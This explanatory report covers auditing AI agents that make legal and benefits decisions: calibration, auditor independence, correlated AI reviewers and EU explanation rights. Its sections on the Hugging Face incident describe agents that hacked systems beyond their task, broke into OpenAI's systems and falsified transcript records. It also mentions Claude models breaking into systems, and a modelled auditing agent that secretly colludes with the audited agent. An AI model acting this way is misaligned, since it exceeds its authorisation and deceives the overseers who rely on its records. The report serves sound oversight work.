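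Models can also base their decisions on different factors than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas the judges' decisions depended on sympathy. Prompts that urged the model to behave more like a judge didn't help. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a newer comparison. On a complicated question of which jurisdiction's law applies, the models followed the rules without a mistake, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

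An agent may state the rule better than the tribunal does and still predict the tribunal's decision badly. The judges' sympathy for a claimant in trouble is irrelevant if the agent's reported confidence of 0.80 means that the rule covers the facts, but ignoring that sympathy is an error if the figure means that the agency would win.

### Where the number comes from

An agency that wants a probability from its agent can get one in several ways, and they don't measure the same thing.

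| Method | What the number measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | What the model writes when someone asks for a probability | Often too high, and sensitive to the prompt |
| Run the model many times | How often it repeats its answer | Every run can make the same mistake |
| Ask several models | How far the models agree | They can share a mistake |
| Train a separate estimator | How often similar answers proved right | Needs past cases with reliable outcomes |

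Agreement between repeated runs measures consistency, not correctness, though it is the most tempting measure of confidence because it looks like a frequency. In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), models answered a follow-up question about what a company could recover under a contract. Of the 84 runs that had got the first question right, 81 chose the same wrong answer to the second, and the other three chose a different wrong answer.

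Claude 3.5 was also much more consistent than accurate. It gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 appeals, but reporting that consistency as 100% confidence would be a mistake, because only 52.9% of its answers overall matched the court's. Even if every match came from the 447 stable questions, the model would have agreed with the court on at most 59% of them. Low agreement between runs is still useful to know about, since an answer that changes from run to run doesn't deserve a confidence of 0.95.

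Asking a second model can catch errors, but it can also send more answerable questions to a person. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of Demir's test items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, that fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person although the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Agreement also depends on the choice of models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 recommended breaking a contract for a better offer 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Averaging the two would give about 52%, which would not describe either model or the law.

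A separately trained estimator has produced the best results so far. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a firm can run on its own computers, on 10,000 items with known answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023. A second version, trained only to imitate another model's probabilities, reached 0.025. Only 64% of its answers were right, but its probabilities reflected that error rate.

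Such an estimator learns from a particular kind of case. Demir cites studies in which the calibration of similar models shifted with the wording of a question, and one model kept reporting high confidence after researchers removed the information it needed. The invented agency should train the estimator on a random sample of files that human specialists have decided, test it on different files, and send a case to a caseworker when repeated runs give different answers or a second model disagrees with the first.

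### Scales that lawyers and intelligence analysts use

American tax advisers have for decades written opinions stating how confident they are that a client's treatment of an item would survive a challenge. Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels* lists six levels, from "not frivolous" up to "should". Five correspond to rules that protect people from penalties, while "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations.

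| Level | What the rules fix | Customary chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | A minimum, without a percentage | 10–20% |
| Reasonable basis | "Significantly higher" than not frivolous | 20–25%, or one in three |
| Realistic possibility of success | About one in three, under a former rule | About one in three |
| Substantial authority | Between reasonable basis and more likely than not | About 40% |
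| More likely than not | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Should | Nothing | About 60% |

An older rule, *Substantial authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defined "more likely than not" as a greater than 50% likelihood of success in litigation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes "reasonable basis" without giving a number, and excludes positions that are "merely arguable". Most of the other percentages are set by custom, which varies even within one law firm. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts reasonable basis at 20% or 25%, while the firm's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* puts it at one in three.

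According to The Tax Adviser, the confidence levels in tax opinions express the chance of success if someone challenges the position, so an adviser can't raise the figure because an audit is unlikely. A benefits agency should follow the same rule and not report higher confidence in a decision because the claimant is unlikely to appeal.

The labels would be misleading in a repayment letter. A legal argument with a 45% chance of success has "substantial authority", which sounds strong even though the argument is probably wrong. The scale was built to decide when a taxpayer deserves a penalty. A fairly weak argument is enough to avoid one, but demanding money from somebody should require a stronger argument.

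Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires US intelligence analysts to separate how likely an event is from how confident they are in that judgment, which tax opinions combine. Analysts express likelihood on a scale of seven bands, such as "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%). Their confidence depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. The directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

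An audit report needs to state a probability separately from the amount of evidence behind it. If tribunals have upheld 120 of 200 similar demands, 60% is a solid figure. If they have upheld three of five, two more rulings could change the figure to 43% or 71%. A reader who sees only "60%" can't tell which case applies.

### How readers understand "likely"

Words alone are a poor substitute for numbers when reporting confidence. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

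Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the ICD 203 probability terms on 924 people (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). Without a guide to the terms, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time on average. A table they could open with a click, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help much. Printing the range in brackets directly after the word raised the match to 66%.

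Readers of AI output have similar trouble. The raters in the study by Nias and colleagues agreed least about how uncertain an answer seemed, perhaps partly because they had rated few of the same answers. Among pairs of raters who had marked at least five of the same answers, agreement averaged 0.60 on another measure. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, an agency shouldn't rely on a caseworker to infer a confidence level of 0.70 from the tone of a paragraph.

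### The case against giving any number

Some lawyers would rather not express confidence in a legal conclusion as a number. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word already assumes there is one correct answer. Linna and Linna explain that legislators often choose words like "reasonable" because they want judges to decide case by case. A figure of 0.80 can make such a decision look like a measurement. Few agencies will have enough decided cases to test the figure, and a busy caseworker may trust a number with two decimal places more than the argument behind it.

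These are good reasons to distrust an untested number, but the agency still has to decide whether to send the demand. If nobody writes down a probability, somebody still applies a threshold, and no one can check it. "We are fairly confident" can't be scored against later rulings or multiplied with other estimates. Each of the invented agent's three probabilities looked reassuringly high, but multiplying them showed that the debt probably didn't exist.

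The objection is strongest when the question is what an open-ended word means. There, a range with reasons is more honest than a single number. If the evidence is missing, or the law really leaves the choice to the judge, the auditors should say so and give no number.

### A completed entry for the repayment case

In this entry for the invented case, the auditors split the agent's 0.80 confidence into a question about the meaning of "couple" and a question about these two people. They can't assign a probability to whether the claimant should have known to report a partner, but they can set an upper limit on confidence in the whole claim by assuming that this probability is 1.

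| Part of the entry | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Conclusion under review | The claimant owes the money because she lived with a partner and should have reported it. |
| Standard applied | The agency has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, under the law in force in the disputed months. Its own policy requires 0.80 before it sends a demand. |
| Facts: did the two live together? | 0.39 to 0.68 if 5% of such claimants live with a partner, and 0.20 to 0.82 if that rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The agent gave 0.85. The basis is weak: two records, which may share a source. |
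| Interpretation: can people who keep their money separate be a couple? | 0.85 to 0.95. The basis is moderate: several tribunals have said yes, but no higher court has ruled. |
| Application: if they lived together, were these two a couple? | 0.70 to 0.85. The basis is weak: nobody asked either of them about the relationship. |
| Should she have known to report it? | Undecidable from the record. The file doesn't show whether the agency's letter about reporting changes reached her. The agent's 0.70 has no support. |
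| Whole claim | At most 0.66 (0.82 × 0.95 × 0.85), even if she should have known. The agency should not have sent the demand. |
| Strongest contrary argument | A man who had moved out would probably have corrected his address in at least one of the two places within a few months. |
| What would change this view | A tenancy agreement showing where he lived, proof that the letter arrived, the claimant's own account, or a higher court's ruling on couples with separate finances. |

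## Choosing reviewers who are independent

In the invented case, the auditors concluded that the agency should not have sent the repayment demand. This is awkward for the agency, which may have to reopen many similar demands, and for the developer that supplied the agent. Outsiders will trust the conclusion only if neither the agency nor the developer could have steered the auditors towards a milder one.

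Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for AI agents. An auditor with no financial stake in the agency may still use the same model as the agent, or rely on logs that the agency can edit.

### Three scales and a weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The evidence scale is the one that runs from the agent's own account up to records produced in attested hardware. The other two work like this:

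| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, under the same managers | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools, with at most a shared cloud service |
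| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |

If a supplier won't reveal which model it uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1. A person who repeats a check by hand shares no AI component with the agent, so that check gets a 3.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the agent's own model (0) to read an account the agent wrote about itself (0), the overall grade is 0. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor can approve decisions it knows were bad, an auditor with the agent's blind spots can miss what the agent missed, and altered records can mislead even a careful auditor.

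### How nine AI reviewers can amount to two

The technology scale rests on some simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent's own checks miss 10% of faults, and so does a second reviewer. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of ρ and each party misses a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, the share of faults that both miss is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. An independent reviewer with the same 10% miss rate would catch 90 of those, while the correlated reviewer catches only about 50. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal this difference, because both miss 10% of faults overall.

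Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the 0.44 from a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli of nine AI judges from seven model families. The nine carried about as much information as two independent votes. For n reviewers, the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which for nine judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2. With this correlation, even a thousand judges would amount to fewer than 2.3 votes. If nine models all endorsed the repayment demand, the auditors should therefore treat that as roughly two opinions. Buying the models from different suppliers would not be enough to prevent this, because Kohli's judges already came from seven families.

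The figure is uncertain because Kohli's judges rated generated text, and the correlation between auditors could be higher or lower. Also, a correlation between pairs does not determine how often every reviewer on a panel will miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults are undetectable to any reviewer who shares the agent's technology, in which case a panel of nine would miss about 4.6% of faults, hardly fewer than a panel of two. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation would arise if some faults were simply harder to spot than others. A panel of nine would then miss only 0.9%. The two assumptions give the same result for two reviewers and differ only with three or more, so testing reviewers in pairs cannot show which is right.

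Reviewers can also make the same mistakes even if they share no technology. Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Human reviewers from different organisations may also make mistakes on the same difficult files.

### Does the weakest link predict a weak audit?

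Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule on a mathematical model of an agent that checks invoices. The model includes four faults: hidden instructions that suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log, and an auditing agent that secretly cooperates with the agent under audit. An audit reveals a fault if the records contain a trace of it and the reviewer catches it and reports it.

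The resulting detection rates are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator 100%. They also assume that when a reviewer uses the agent's own model, 90% of its misses have the same cause as the agent's.

| Audit | Grades for control, technology and evidence | Overall grade | Detection rate for the worst-detected fault |
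|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, different supplier, witnessed records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

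Taking the lowest of the three grades works better than averaging them. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstated the protection against the worst-detected fault 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overstated it only 16% of the time but understated it more often. The three methods were almost equally good at ranking audits from weak to strong. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade mainly because it is easy to read and shows which safeguard needs work.

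Audits with the same overall grade can differ greatly in what they detect. Two of the audits in the table have an overall grade of 1, but one detects at least half of every kind of fault and the other has no chance of detecting a rewritten log. The first also performs better than the audit with a grade of 2. The rule treats a 2 for control as equal to a 2 for technology, though nobody has shown that they are equal. An audit report should therefore give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

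The model leaves out false alarms and the faults that human auditors find for themselves, both of which matter to a benefits agency. Because false alarms don't count, a reviewer who objected to every demand would score well. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the model's percentages as expected rates for real systems. When they varied two of their assumptions within plausible limits, the first audit in the table detected between 2.0% and 15.7% of the faults it could detect at all, compared with 5.9% originally.

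### Human and AI reviewers

Human reviewers get a better grade for technological independence than most AI reviewers, but they read slowly. This was a problem for the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, who had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each transcript held only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 70 working years to read them all.

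METR, the nonprofit that led the investigation, therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

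The choice of model was a further problem, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Models tend to prefer text they might have written. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which GPT-4, a much older model, scored 0.52 for this preference, where 0 means none. METR's reviewing agents showed a similar bias. When one attacker gave malicious code an innocent description, the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have been too severe, partly because other agents had approved the act. METR saw no evidence that its reviewers were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

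Having a person supervise the AI reviewer solves only part of this problem, because people tend to accept the output of a machine that is usually reliable. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its incorrect recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

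Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person, never an AI system, to sign the audit's opinion. A signature helps only if someone has checked the work. In 2025, Australia's employment department published an assurance review of its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor with a book that did not exist.

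The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge had found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a generative AI system in writing the review. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

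Readers of the first version could not tell which claims had real sources. The department may still be right about the recommendations, because a false footnote does not make a conclusion false. Deloitte would probably have scored 2 for control, because it was a separate organisation that the department hired and paid. Neither that score nor the other two scales would have revealed the invented references, because the scales measure whether a reviewer is free and able to find faults, not whether the reviewer was careful.

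The remedy takes fairly little effort. Before an audit report goes out, someone other than its writer should open every source that a conclusion depends on. Human reviewers can also limit automation bias by scoring a file before they see the AI's verdict on it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside review depends on the terms reviewers get. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July 2026. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and another two in mid-August.

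METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 of free model use. METR had ample other funding, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it relied on OpenAI for the evidence, which may have made it more dependent than a fee would have.

OpenAI also set limits on what the investigators could examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, or the agents' later break-in to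 OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators tested how complete their evidence was. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages related to Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

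OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could link 99 to an agent in their collection. With the fuller data, they could work out which agents had read and written what, and so reconstruct the large joint projects that the attack grew out of. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was an agent's name. The investigation might well have ended after the second visit, and the published account would then have lacked all of these findings.

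OpenAI also used its right to redact the public report, though it could not stop the investigators from describing the scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR admits it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

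Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow for an incident of this size. They objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack, and some refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. The criticism seems fair, given what METR itself had asked for in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal to let investigators run every model involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and take weeks or months if necessary. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

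On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the investigation would get about a 2 for control and a 1 for evidence, because OpenAI kept the logs. Where GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own copies, the technology grade would be 0, and so would the overall grade. An overall 0 seems too harsh, because the investigators published unwelcome findings, including that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data when they said theirs was incomplete, but they had no right to insist on this, and another company might have refused.

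### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR has a more generous agreement with Anthropic for its investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, lasts eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

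Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. METR's list of updates up to 5 November contains no report on these incidents. This is only weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also omits METR's published report on Hugging Face. On 5 November, METR published an 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out that this study is separate from the incident investigation.

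Two other METR reviews show how Anthropic's terms have changed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal report, under an older arrangement.

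METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is valuable because it lets readers discount a conclusion whose evidence they can't see. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

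UK AISI also intends to have METR review UK AISI's own incident from July. METR, a nonprofit, would then have examined incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and a government institute. If METR has a blind spot, all three reviews will share it, even if each is independent of the organisation under review. Governments and funders could reduce this risk by supporting a second organisation with comparable skills.

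### When the audited party chooses the auditor

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the law defines an auditor's independence only by the auditor's ties to the audited party. The employer or its software supplier can choose and pay the auditor, which corresponds to a 2 for control.

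In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about automated hiring tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. For most of the 391 employers, an outsider can't tell from the public record whether they had no such tool or ignored the law, which is what the title refers to.

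The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Both reviewers were independent of the employers, so the difference probably comes from how thoroughly each of them looked.

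The New York figures show that employers rarely publish an audit when they can decide for themselves whether they need one, but they don't show that the auditors were lenient. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about leniency. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

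Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the limit was measurable, false reports were easier to detect than a lenient judgment about an agent's reasoning would be. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It is still good evidence that the financial arrangement as a whole affects what auditors report.

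### What internal reviewers do better

Internal reviewers know the systems, can start at once and usually have the deepest access. Outside reviewers often depend on their help. The METR team interviewed nine researchers at OpenAI in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. When OpenAI searched for who had written the 15 messages about Hugging Face, it found six of the writers in the same transcripts in which METR had found three.

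Some tests are practical only for insiders. Anthropic's replays and internal measurements led it to withdraw its more comfortable first explanation, which is evidence that a company can correct itself. But the fourth incident was discovered because staff were assembling transcripts for METR, so the prospect of an outside review seems to have improved the internal one.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model also supports internal review under some conditions. An internal team with separate technology and attested records catches 85.9% of the hardest faults, while an outside firm using the agent's model family catches 9.9%. The internal team therefore reveals more faults if it reports more than about 10% of what it catches. These figures are assumed, but an agency with a limited budget might reasonably buy its internal auditors a different model from the agent's before hiring an outside firm that would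 use the same one.

An experienced caseworker in the invented agency would know straight away that the address database returns at most 50 entries per search, while an outside auditor might take weeks to find out. But the caseworker's manager may have chosen the database, and may not want to learn how many demands it has spoiled. So the agency's staff should retrieve and explain the records, and outsiders should choose the sample and write the verdict.

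### Levels of assurance

Auditors also need to report how much they were in a position to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Testing access to one system and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
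| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company, and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

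The requirements for independence become stricter at each level. At the first, auditors declare their conflicts of interest. The second adds waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company, and bars auditors from depending too heavily on one client. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The fourth would probably need government involvement.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately. They expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and the others in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend the first as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, and would benefit if companies commissioned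 more audits. Their descriptions of what each level can miss are still useful, because without them a company could present a three-week test as proof that it has nothing to hide.

METR's work at OpenAI is hard to place in this scheme because it examined one incident, not a whole company. The investigators saw more internal records than the first level requires, but they had only six days on site and took some of OpenAI's statements on trust. Readers should therefore probably treat the result as closer to limited than to moderate assurance.

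An audit of the invented benefits agency would be much cheaper, since its reviewers would mostly read case files. At two hours per file, a sample of 299 demands would take about 600 hours. If a reviewer costs £50 an hour, that is £30,000, or £60,000 if two reviewers read each file. A public audit office could appoint and pay the reviewers, which would earn a 3 on the control scale. The reviewers could use a model from a different supplier to scan all 4,000 demands, as long as they scored their own sample first. If the agency has kept only ordinary logs, the audit's overall grade will still be 1, whichever reviewers are chosen.

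The audit report should also state who paid, who could remove material before publication, and which requests for records the agency refused. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without an adequate reason. In the repayment case, if nobody kept the delivery record for the agency's letter about reporting changes, the auditors can't determine whether the claimant should have known to report a partner. But if the record exists and the agency won't show it, they may assume that the letter never arrived.

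## What the people affected can check

The claimant in the invented case can't replay the agent or appoint its auditors, but she knows who lived in her home, and the agency and the auditors don't. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) says an agent's users need "actionable explanations and recourse", but lists only "aggregate transparency" for third parties. The claimant never used the agent, so, read literally, the paper would give her statistics about the agency when she needs her own file.

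She may want to check four separate things.

| What she wants to check | What she would need to see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The facts about her were right | The address record and the bill as the agent saw them, with dates, and whether the search stopped early | The records also describe the man |
| The agency applied its stated rule | The 0.80 threshold, the agent's three probabilities and the name of any approver | The agency or its supplier may claim secrecy |
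| The audit examined cases like hers | The list the auditors drew from, how they drew, and their results for demands based on an address match | Other claimants' files are private |
| The auditor was free to find fault | Who chose and paid the auditor, who could cut the report, and which records the agency withheld | The terms may be confidential |

A decision that passes one check may still fail another. The agency could apply its rule correctly to an address record that was two years out of date, or it could break the rule even though the record was right, as it did here. If the claimant had the three probabilities and the threshold, she could discover that breach with simple arithmetic.

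She may also learn little about demands like hers from a good result for the agency as a whole. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 demands rest on an address match and a bill in another person's name. A random sample of 59 demands with no errors is enough to put the overall error rate below 5%, but it would include only about six of these 400. Finding no errors in six cases supports only the claim that fewer than 39% of demands like hers were wrong. She should therefore ask for both the overall error rate and the number of similar cases in the sample.

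### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets her ask for the data the agency holds about her. If the agency automated the decision, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises.

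Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own point of view and contest the decision. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* also describes these safeguards. A benefits agency would probably rely on the third exception, under which the law that authorises the automation must provide suitable safeguards. A claimant's protections therefore depend partly on where she lives.

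An agency might not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a caseworker approve whatever the agent proposes. In a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. But SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, so the ruling would have to be extended to cover a caseworker in the same office.

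In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what Article 15 requires, in a case against the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the firm's automated assessment, although her credit score was good. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

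The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet for an AI agent's decision. The invented agency could copy its explanation from the reasoning trace, which cites an address record, a bill and three probabilities. But the auditors' replays showed that the address match largely produced the demand, and that without it the agency would probably not have written to the claimant. To explain the decision accurately, the agency would have to tell her this, and it can't honestly do so unless somebody has run the replays.

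Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, such as the entry in the repayment case showing when the man moved out.

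### Article 86 and its disputed start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by a high-risk system's output to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so Article 86 could help a claimant even if a caseworker made the final choice. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR may for a fully automated decision.

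Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general application date in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, this delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

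An agency could still argue that the right has no effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and under the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, they don't apply to benefits systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislators chose not to postpone Chapter IX. Neither argument is obviously wrong, so she would do better to base her request on the GDPR where she can.

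BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should contain enough for a person to recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to a regulator. That broad reading fits the Court's reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet, which tied the explanation to the ability to challenge the decision. It also goes beyond what Article 86 clearly requires, since an agency could describe the main elements of a decision without mentioning that nobody had validated its model. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know that an AI system was involved.

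### Whether explanations help people to spot errors

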